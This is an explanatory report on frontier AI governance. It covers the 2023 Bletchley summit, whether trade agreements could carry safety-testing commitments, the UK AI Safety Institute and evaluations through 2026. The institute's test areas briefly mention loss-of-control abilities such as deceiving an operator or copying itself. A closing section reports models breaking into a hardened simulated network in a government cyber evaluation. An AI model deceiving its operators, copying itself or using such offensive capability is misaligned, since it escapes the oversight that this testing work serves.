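# Cross-border governance of frontier AI: the Bletchley summit and whether trade agreements can carry AI safety commitments

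## Why frontier AI crosses borders and how trade agreements bind governments

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. The definition comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to in England that November. The definition sets no fixed threshold, so a model that counts as frontier AI this year may not next year. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that people fail to control. They called many of these risks "inherently international in nature".

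Frontier AI crosses borders, but governments mostly make law for their own territory. Cross-border governance of frontier AI is the attempt to close that gap. One possible tool is the trade agreement, a treaty in which governments promise to open their markets to each other. Trade agreements were designed for tariffs and customs rules, but they attract interest for AI governance because a government that breaks one can lose something of value.

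### One model, three countries

A frontier model consists of code and weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Because the weights are a file, a company can copy them to another continent in hours. This makes it harder to establish who can regulate a model than who can regulate a car or a drug.

Suppose a company trains a model in the United States, runs it in a data centre in Malaysia and sells access to hospitals in Chile.

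During training, the US government has by far the most control, because the staff, the chips and the only copies of the weights are all within reach of American courts and inspectors. It could demand an evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves) or forbid the release. Few governments are ever in this position. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes advanced model development and large-scale computing power as concentrated in a small number of countries. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the index, says American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30.

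Once the company copies the weights to Malaysia, a second government has some control over them. Malaysia can license the data centre, inspect it and set conditions on what runs there. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who mapped where public cloud companies keep their AI chips, start from the idea that states hosting these chips are better placed to impose their rules on AI than states without them. Deloitte cites Oxford Internet Institute research that found public AI computing in only 34 countries, 24 of which had enough for training. Hosting brings less control than it seems to, because the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. An American cloud provider in Malaysia therefore answers to two governments.

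Chile comes last and has the fewest options. A doctor's question leaves the country as data and the answer returns the same way, without passing through customs. Chile can regulate its hospitals and any local office the company has, but it can't send an inspector to Texas or Johor. It can also set conditions on the sale and block the service if the company refuses them. How well that works depends on how much the company wants Chilean customers. If the company would rather leave than show anyone its weights, Chile avoids the risk but loses access to the product.

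Brookings (2026) studied "AI sovereignty", the effort to gain independent control over AI infrastructure and its use, and concluded that controlling the full chain is structurally infeasible for almost any country. Most countries will therefore import frontier AI, and the natural way for their governments to influence it is to set conditions on market access. Trade agreements exist largely to constrain such conditions.

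### The example law

One hypothetical statute makes the problem concrete. Call it the example law:

> No frontier model may be sold in the country until a government body has tested it with access to its code and weights.

The testing body could be an AI safety institute, a government office that tests advanced models and researches their risks. The law's wording treats domestic and foreign models alike, but in a country with no frontier developer of its own, every company that has to comply is foreign, so a foreign government could call the law a trade barrier. The demand for code also creates friction, because many recent trade agreements contain a source code clause, a promise not to demand a foreign firm's source code as a condition of selling its software. If a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, there may also be no sale for the law to forbid.

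### The kinds of trade agreement

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the agreements that set the basic rules for most of the world's trade. Their guiding principle is non-discrimination. SECO's *Basic principles of the WTO*, a factsheet from the Swiss economics ministry, divides it into two duties. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a government that grants an advantage to one country must grant it to every WTO member. Under national treatment, it must not treat foreign goods worse than similar domestic ones. On the face of it, Chile could not test American models but exempt Chinese or Chilean ones. For services, national treatment applies only in the sectors a government has chosen to open.

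A free trade agreement (FTA) is a treaty in which two or more countries open their markets to each other beyond WTO terms. That would ordinarily breach most-favoured-nation treatment, so the WTO agreements make an exception for FTAs that meet certain conditions. Khorana and Mahate (2026) report in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* that 375 trade agreements are now in force.

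WTO members have barely updated their rules for the internet, so governments have written newer rules into FTAs. Many FTAs now have a digital trade chapter, which covers matters such as data flows, software and online services. Burri, in *Digital Trade*, counted 432 trade agreements concluded between 2000 and 2023. Of these, 214 had provisions relevant to digital trade and 122 had a dedicated chapter. The most copied model is the chapter in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven Pacific Rim countries, including Chile and Malaysia, agreed in 2017.

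Some governments have gone further and signed digital economy agreements (DEAs), treaties on digital trade that often include articles on cooperation over new technology. Burri found only six. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed one of them, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, in 2020. It includes an article on AI and groups its commitments into modules so that other countries can pick from them. South Korea joined in 2024.

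### Binding clauses, soft clauses and exceptions

Every clause in a trade agreement is part of a treaty, but clauses differ enormously in how strongly they bind governments, depending on their verbs. Khorana and Mahate grade clauses on a scale from "may", "encourage" and "promote" at the weak end to "shall", "shall not" and "must" at the strong end.

The CPTPP's rule on data is a binding clause, under which each party "shall allow the cross-border transfer of information by electronic means" for business purposes. If a government blocks such transfers, another party can point to the breach. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has a best-endeavours clause on government data, under which a government that publishes information "shall endeavour to ensure" that it is machine-readable. Best-endeavours clauses commit a government only to try, to cooperate or to recognise something.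 They are hard to breach, and a government that made a feeble attempt to make its data machine-readable and failed has probably complied.

Governments have tended to bind themselves in areas where exporters wanted market access. Khorana and Mahate found that, in 16 agreements with rules relevant to AI, governments made binding promises far more often on data flows and on where companies may keep their computers than on open government data or digital infrastructure.

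Trade agreements allow governments to depart from even binding clauses in some circumstances. A general exception excuses measures that a government needs for aims such as health, safety or public order, and a security exception excuses measures it takes for its essential security interests. Digital trade chapters often add a further exception to a particular promise. A CPTPP party may restrict data flows for a "legitimate public policy objective" if the restriction does not discriminate arbitrarily, is not a disguised trade restriction, and goes no further than the objective requires. Governments tend to lose on conditions like these. Burri calls the WTO tests that the CPTPP drafters drew on extremely hard to pass.

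### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's introduction to dispute settlement, *A unique contribution*, describes disputes as "essentially about broken promises". The procedure for settling them is set out in the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994).

The complaining government first asks for consultations. If they fail after 60 days, it can request a panel, normally of three trade specialists. The defendant can block the first request but not the second, which can be stopped only by a consensus that the complainant would have to join. If the panel finds a breach, it recommends that the losing government bring its measure into line within a reasonable period, usually no more than 15 months. If the government still has not complied, the two sides negotiate compensation. If that fails, the winner may ask permission to retaliate by withdrawing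 trade benefits from the loser, for instance by raising tariffs.

If the winner of a WTO case retaliates, the retaliation must be equivalent to the harm that the breach does to the winner's trade benefits, and it does not make up for past harm. As Vidigal explains in *Remedies and Compliance*, the winner gets a finding that the other side must change its measure, but no damages. A government that passes a law in breach of WTO rules therefore risks having to change the law or face limited retaliation for as long as it keeps it.

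A dispute over online gambling, which crosses borders as data just as access to an AI model does, went through the whole procedure. The US trade representative's case history, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, begins in March 2003, when Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws shut out its gambling companies. The US list of service sectors it would open to foreigners did not name gambling, but the panel read the entry "other recreational services (except sporting)" to include it. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, upheld that result. The US government had promised more than it may have realised. A government writing an AI law could likewise find that its old commitments on computer services bind it in ways it did not expect.

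The United States then invoked the general exception for public morals and public order. The Appellate Body accepted that the three federal laws at issue were necessary for that purpose. The United States still lost because it had not shown that it met the exception's opening conditions, which forbid applying a law in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade.

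Antigua gained little from winning, because a small country's threat to withdraw trade benefits puts little pressure on a large one. The United States missed its April 2006 deadline to comply, and in December 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend its obligations on American intellectual property, up to a value of US$21 million a year. The case had taken four years and nine months to reach that point. In January 2025 the Antiguan government saw its hopes of a settlement fading, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025).

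Compliance came faster when the complainant was the larger economy. In February 2023 Mexico banned genetically engineered corn in dough and tortillas and ordered its agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States challenged the measures before a USMCA panel, and USTR's *United States Prevails in USMCA Dispute on Biotech Corn* (2024) reports a win on all seven claims. The panel found that Mexico had based its measures neither on relevant international standards nor on an appropriate risk assessment, according to conclusions reproduced by a Canadian campaign group in CBAN's *Excerpt from the Final Report* (2024). It also found that no exception in the agreement covered them, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *United States Prevailed in USMCA Dispute Against Mexico on Genetically Modified Corn*. USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving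 USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* (2025) reports that Mexico declared both measures ineffective less than seven weeks after the ruling. Mexico imported $5.6 billion of American corn in 2024 and also had a very large export market to consider. The case concerned food safety rules that have no direct counterpart for AI, but it shows how a panel can treat a precaution whose scientific basis it finds inadequate.

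Mexico could not appeal, but a government that loses at the WTO can, and this has become the system's weak point. The Appellate Body has no members because the United States blocks new appointments. A government that appeals a panel ruling today can therefore stall the case indefinitely, since the ruling cannot take effect until the appeal is over and nobody can hear it. EU diplomats argue in *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (EEAS, 2026) that the WTO has not guaranteed binding two-stage dispute settlement since 11 December 2019. In February 2026 the United States itself appealed to the empty Appellate Body against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. On 24 November 2026 a group of 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats,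 and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, so WTO rulings can still bind in disputes between them. FTA panels do not depend on the Appellate Body.

A political declaration has none of these legal mechanisms, even in weakened form. At Bletchley, governments resolved to cooperate and keep talking, and expressly accepted that their approaches might differ. They took on no legal duty to test a model, so they needed no exceptions. A country that did nothing afterwards might face criticism, but no panel could rule against it, and other governments would gain no right to withdraw trade benefits.

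### Two questions for trade law

The example law raises two separate questions, and people who discuss trade and AI safety often run them together.

One question is whether trade rules leave room for the law when a government wants to test frontier models and a trading partner objects. The government has an obligation to allow market access and cites safety as its defence. The gambling and corn cases both followed this pattern. An earlier Brookings study of foundational AI, meaning large models that others build on, finds little cause for concern because the commitments on data flows and source code all have exceptions that leave governments room to pursue other legitimate goals. It is less certain that the exceptions would cover a demand for a model's weights.

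The other question is whether trade rules could require the law. It arises when a government doesn't want to test frontier models, or has stopped testing them, and its trading partners want to hold it to a promise. The trade agreement would have to make safety itself an obligation, in binding language precise enough for a dispute panel to apply. Retaliation, the usual WTO remedy, fits this case badly because it is set to match the trade benefits that the winning government has lost. When a country stops testing AI models, foreign sellers lose no trade and may even gain some.

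## What the 2023 Bletchley summit agreed and what it left open

The AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, produced two texts, neither of them legally binding. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a broad statement about the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and ten companies endorsed a statement on safety testing. Only the testing statement addresses the same subject as the example law, and it is much weaker.

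### Why the UK called the summit and who came

When the UK government announced its plans for the summit in September 2023, it argued that AI poses risks "in ways that do not respect national boundaries". The timing had more to do with investment. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to organise the summit as the prime minister's representative, explained the timing to MPs a week after the summit (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then its best model, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do, and by default a very wide range of people would have access to them.

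A guide to the event, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set out five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need to act on them
- a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint research, including the evaluation of models and new standards
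- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

The organisers concentrated on the risks of misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack that AI made easier, and loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. They left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

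The organisers planned a small meeting of about 100 participants, though about 150 took part. The list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from industry. Half of the industry group had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Seven multilateral organisations attended, including the United Nations and the OECD but not the WTO.

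China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent were also on the participant list. Rappler reported that some MPs in the governing party criticised the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China. Sunak replied in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that a serious strategy had to begin with all the leading AI powers.

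### The wording of the Declaration

The full definition of frontier AI in the UK government's published text of the Declaration covers both the most capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, meaning some systems built for a single task. Its benchmark, "today's most advanced models", changes as the technology advances, so an official enforcing the example law would first have to set a threshold that a company could check before launching a product.

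The signatories' strongest warning was of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of these models. They did not estimate how likely such harm was or use the word "existential". Even so, the United States and China had both agreed to the warning, and Sunak claimed that the world had lacked a shared understanding of the risks until that week. Participants in a roundtable on loss of control that day, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, were similarly cautious. They thought that current models posed no existential risk but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models, according to the chairs' notes, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

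The Declaration sets a two-part agenda. On science, governments will identify risks of shared concern and build an evidence-based understanding of them. On policy, they will build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", which means that each will write its own. They list likely measures, including more transparency from developers, ways to measure what models can do, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government, but do not promise to adopt any of them by a particular date.

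The Bletchley Declaration repeatedly qualifies its commitments. "As appropriate" occurs three times and "where appropriate" twice. Governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, which makes only the commitment to act conditional. The phrase "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" occurs twice, once about how countries classify risks and once about how their approaches may differ.

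Nearly all of the Declaration uses verbs that are weak by treaty standards. Governments affirm, welcome, note, encourage and resolve, but the word "shall" never appears. "Must" appears once, in a clause about considering safety throughout the life of an AI system, which does not assign that duty to anyone. Under the Declaration, developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but governments only "encourage" them to be open about their plans. When an MP asked whether the Declaration was binding, Clifford answered that it was not a treaty and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. Nothing in the Declaration prevented the example law.

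The Declaration does not mention trade, tariffs, market access or the WTO, although the United States had changed its position on digital trade rules only a week earlier. Governments said they would work through "existing international fora", which could include trade bodies, but nothing suggests that they had trade bodies in mind. In the passage closest to a trade lawyer's concerns, they recognised that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. A government complaining about the example law could quote that line, though the government defending it could quote the line about national circumstances.

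New Zealand, which was on the list of attendees but not among the original signatories, joined on 23 October 2024.

### The safety-testing statement

The second text had a much shorter list of backers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Clifford told MPs there were nine, presumably counting Google once.)

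China's absence prompted speculation about a quarrel. Clifford denied there had been one, saying that the organisers had always planned this session for "like-minded" countries with a history of security cooperation, because the testing would be intrusive. A Chinese minister attended a parallel session that day with ministers from the other countries. Clifford also argued that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so they were "in two separate universes". Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, pointed out that this could change. Even at the time, the argument was weak for models with published weights, because people both inside and outside China could download them.

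The statement makes developers responsible for devising and running safety tests and for finding technical ways to reduce the risks. Governments recognise an "increasing role" in ensuring that someone outside the company also evaluates frontier models. These evaluations should take place before and after deployment and look for dangerous capabilities, especially those that affect national security, public safety and society. Organisations that deploy or use a model share responsibility for using it safely.

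Governments also plan to invest in their own testing capacity and to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards. They plan to share evaluation results with other countries where companies will deploy the model, but only when they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

All this depends on where a developer builds its model, because each government's role in external evaluation covers models "developed within their countries". In the example of a model trained in the United States, run in Malaysia and sold to hospitals in Chile, that role falls to the US government. Chile agreed to the Declaration but not to the testing statement, and Malaysia agreed to neither. The US government might share its results with Chile if it judged that appropriate. But the testing statement leaves intact the responsibilities and powers of governments in countries where companies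 deploy models, so it would not stop Chile from passing the example law.

The summit's testing agreement does not set out what happens if a model does badly in its tests. It does not commit companies to delay a release or fix a problem first, or governments to stop a release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) observed that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when.

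On the same day, the British government published its own account of the discussions, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It presents the outcome in firmer terms than the statement and differs from it at several points.

| Subject | Testing statement | Chair's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests | Countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models |
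| Government capacity | Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in it | Countries "committed, depending on their circumstances", to develop it |
| Companies' part | Developers have a responsibility to test | Companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models |

Trade disputes often depend on differences in wording like the one between "plan" and "committed". "State-led" is a bigger change because, under the statement, a government could do its part by making sure a private laboratory tested a model.

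Sunak called the summit's result a landmark agreement to test new models before release. A week later, a minister told Parliament there was a "joint agreement" on testing (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Axios reported that 27 governments had agreed to test models, but the statement on testing lists ten countries and the EU.

Clifford told the committee that little bound the companies to the agreement: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow." He thought they had entered into it in good faith, and three leading developers had agreed earlier that year to give the government access to their models.

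Clifford also explained that the government wanted access to models in the form the public would get them. If a company offered only a chatbot, officials would test the chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, officials would need to do the same. The tests would have to cover the whole model only if the developer planned to publish it all. Clifford said the government had not asked for full weights because "you do not need that to do the testing we have described".

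That answer makes the example law harder to defend, because the law requires code and weights for every frontier model. A government defending it before a trade panel would have to explain why it needed more access than the British testers did. It could reply that testing a model through a chatbot does not show what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it would have to make that case itself, since nobody at Bletchley agreed to it.

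### The UK AI Safety Institute

Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which would carry out Britain's share of the testing. The institute was a permanent version of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023 and given £100 million. Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur, stayed on as chair. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

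The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defines its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It had three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The first evaluations were to cover four areas:

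- capabilities that could help an attacker, for instance in cybercrime or biology
- effects on society, such as biased outputs and manipulation
- the strength of a system's own safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving an operator or copying itself

Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, gave MPs three reasons for testing models inside government. Companies racing to market have an incentive to cut testing short. If they tested their own models, they would also be "marking their own homework", in Sunak's phrase. And the science of evaluation was so new that it needed public funding. Clifford added that companies lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that some tests require. He also gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for six months before release, when it had no significant rival in chatbots. With rivals,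 each month of testing would be a month of lost sales.

According to its founding paper, the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests. It had no legal right to see a model's code and weights, so it depended on companies to give it access voluntarily. It also had no power to keep an untested model off the market. The example law would require both powers, though separate authorities could hold them.

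The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit, and the British institute arranged to work with it and with Singapore's government, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The British institute's first task was to prepare a process for testing the models companies would release in 2024. A week after the launch, Mian told MPs that he would not yet call the institute fully operational.

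### The science report

All the countries present also backed a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a group of academics would write the report, a panel representing the participating countries would advise them, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The group would summarise existing research instead of doing new work, make no policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit.

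Sunak compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body through which scientists assess climate research for governments. Clifford was warier of the analogy but described a similar aim of moving countries towards a consensus on the science before they argued about policy. Governments would nominate experts without large commercial interests, mostly academics, so that countries without an AI industry could take part on equal terms. China joined this work, though it had no part in the testing statement.

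Bell asked whether the report would be out of date before 28 countries could agree on it. Clifford answered that this was why the next summit would come after six months instead of twelve, and that Bengio had taken the job on that schedule.

A scientific report like this could help a government in a trade dispute. Mexico lost its corn case partly because the panel found that its measures were not based on an appropriate risk assessment. A government that restricted frontier models could cite a report in which its opponent had taken part. But the report would help only on whether the risk is real. It contains no policy recommendations, so it could not show that testing with access to weights was the right response.

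### Policies left for later summits

In the Chair's summary, the UK listed eight "more ambitious policies" that participants had discussed and would return to at the next summits, which South Korea and France had agreed to host. Some of these policies are closer to the example law than anything governments agreed to at Bletchley.

Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. The example law would provide one for testing. But Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported that Sunak, in a speech a week before the summit, had said Britain would not rush to regulate and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Participants agreed that the world needed common safety standards that scientists could measure, but they did not say who should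 write them.

A more radical suggestion was that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe. They could presume this of all current models or only of those above certain levels of capability, creating "gates" that a model had to pass before deployment. The example law is weaker because it requires a test but no particular result, so a company could still sell a model that did badly. Proving a model safe is also much harder than testing it. Evaluators can show that a model helped someone plan an attack, but they cannot try every question a user might ask. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the summit that complex algorithms could never be exhaustively tested, and wanted developers above all to act quickly when problems arose.

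Participants also disagreed about who should supply the proof. The roundtable on the role of scientists concluded that the burden of proof should stay with the companies selling AI. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown report in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that Sunak rejected this at his closing press conference. He thought companies had a moral responsibility to develop AI safely, but that monitoring and testing it was primarily the government's job.

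Some participants wanted governments to test models during training as well as before and after release. Testing during training could catch a dangerous capability before a thief could steal the finished model or the company's own staff began to rely on it. Realistically, only a government with some power over the developer could do this testing. A condition of sale like the example law applies much later, when the company wants to enter the market.

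Summit participants disagreed about open models. The roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accepted that they bring transparency and help researchers, but noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported that Wu, the Chinese vice-minister, by contrast wanted AI technology available to the public on open-source terms. When MPs asked Clifford what the big unanswered questions were, he put open models first. Supporters, he said, don't want a few American companies to control the technology, while opponents regard publication as irreversible proliferation. The example law covers only sales, so it may not apply to open models at all.

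The other four items were more varied. Governments could limit how often a model may fail or surprise its users. They could also require tests for particular settings and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. Participants also raised election interference, and the need to share the benefits of AI widely and protect everyone from its harms. The roundtable on loss of control had gone further than any of the eight items and mentioned a possible pause in some frontier development, but the list did not include it.

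### The critics and the organisers' replies

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They objected that the government had shut out the workers and communities AI affects most, while the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and Cantwell-Corn (2023), of Connected by Data, summarised it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

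Others had similar complaints. Executives of medium-sized technology companies told Axios that they had no way to take part. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown noted that no regulators were present. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, was one of three civil society representatives at the leaders' session. She welcomed the promise of testing before release but warned that governments risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

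The organisers replied that a useful discussion had to be small, and that they had held public events beforehand with four institutions, including the Royal Society and the British Academy. Mian also pointed to the range of civil society groups on the guest list. This was a fair point, since Mozilla and the AI Now Institute both signed the letter and attended the summit. But the list included no trade unions, and a seminar at the Royal Society is a poor substitute for attending the summit itself.

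The letter also accused the government of dwelling on remote "existential risks" while people were already losing jobs and loans to algorithms. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that researchers had spent a decade developing technical and policy solutions to the risks of existing AI. He said a summit that defined safety so narrowly felt like a step in the wrong direction. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation was harsher at an event the day before the summit, describing talk of extinction as scientifically ungrounded and a smokescreen for companies that want to escape responsibility, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*.

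Clifford and Mian both rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. They did not consider a model that could help a terrorist a distant problem if it was a year away. They also denied that they had ignored present harms. One roundtable dealt with AI's effects on society, and the new institute had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice when a user seemed to be working class. This was a fair answer to the charge that nobody had discussed bias, but it is harder to reconcile with the government's own guide, which had said that other forums were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation. Clifford himself listed whether discrimination is a safety issue among the questions the summit had not settled.

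Hogarth told delegates that nobody in the room knew for sure what the next increase in computing power would bring. That uncertainty counts against Birhane's confident dismissal of extreme risks as much as against confident predictions of disaster, and it is a good reason to fund evaluations. It doesn't settle how a government should divide its attention between extreme risks and the harms people already suffer.

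Critics thought the summit had produced very little. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the Declaration would have no real effect on how governments regulate AI. She saw more substance in the AI Act that the EU was already negotiating, the executive order on AI that President Biden had just signed, and the code of conduct for developers that the G7 had published. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, supported the summit but said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The British government included the quotation in its own press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

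Clifford did not really dispute that the Declaration was thin. The organisers "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level", he said, and he considered it a huge step to have China at the table. In the summer, the organisers would have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. He expected the follow-up summits to keep up the pressure on governments, which would have to account every six or twelve months for what they had done, including on testing. Julian David, the head of the trade association techUK, was also glad that China and the United States had met in the same room. But he warned that the meetings would fail if they became "a showpiece every six months", and wanted governments to start putting practical measures in place.

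## What happened to the Bletchley commitments after 2023

By the end of 2026 governments had kept most of their Bletchley promises, partly because they had promised little. British officials test frontier models before release, scientists have written the report that the summit commissioned, and ministers have continued to meet. The testing still relies on companies' cooperation. The binding rules for frontier developers come from the EU, individual countries and American states, all of which could legislate without an agreement at the summit.

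### The companies' promises in Seoul

The Bletchley testing statement did not cover what should happen if a model did badly in its tests. In May 2024, at the second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies gave their own answer by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu AI from China, although no Chinese company had backed the testing statement. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

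Each company promised to define what level of risk from a model would be intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. This resembles the "gates" that participants at Bletchley put off, except that each company sets its own limit, judges whether its model is within it and can change it later. The UK government expected leading developers to publish these safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Governments also hoped to have their own proposals to discuss by then, but the Paris summit's closing statement set no risk thresholds.

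Google appeared to break the commitments in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and the episode showed how little the commitments could do in such a case. Signatories may withhold safety information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details, but they should still share it with their home government (Fortune, 2025). They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments help to assess their models, though a company could apparently satisfy that clause by stating that no outsiders do. Google would not tell Fortune whether it had submitted the model to American or British government evaluators.

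That August, in an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company told TIME that it was fulfilling them and that the UK institute was among the testers of its models. But the institute had not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, and Google did not claim in its reply that it had. The lawmakers asked for a timetable for future safety reports but had no means of compelling Google to provide one.

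### Access to models before release

In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four big developers that had agreed to give the UK institute models before release had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

Access then improved. The British and American institutes agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of the year they had examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to AISI's list of publications. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. That is a respectable record, given that AISI has no legal right to see any of them. In September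 2025 it still described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

AISI also tests models from countries that never joined the Bletchley testing statement. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found its cyber capabilities behind those of the leading American models. In another study, AISI estimated that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap it measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. A government can test models like these without asking the developer, because the weights are public. The example law's demand for weights is therefore easiest to meet for open-weight models, although their distribution would also be the hardest to control under the law.

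### What a state evaluation looks like in 2026

In November 2026 AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network that evaluators ask a model to break into). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, which contained a weakness for the model to find, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

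GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its quickest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. A model had first completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

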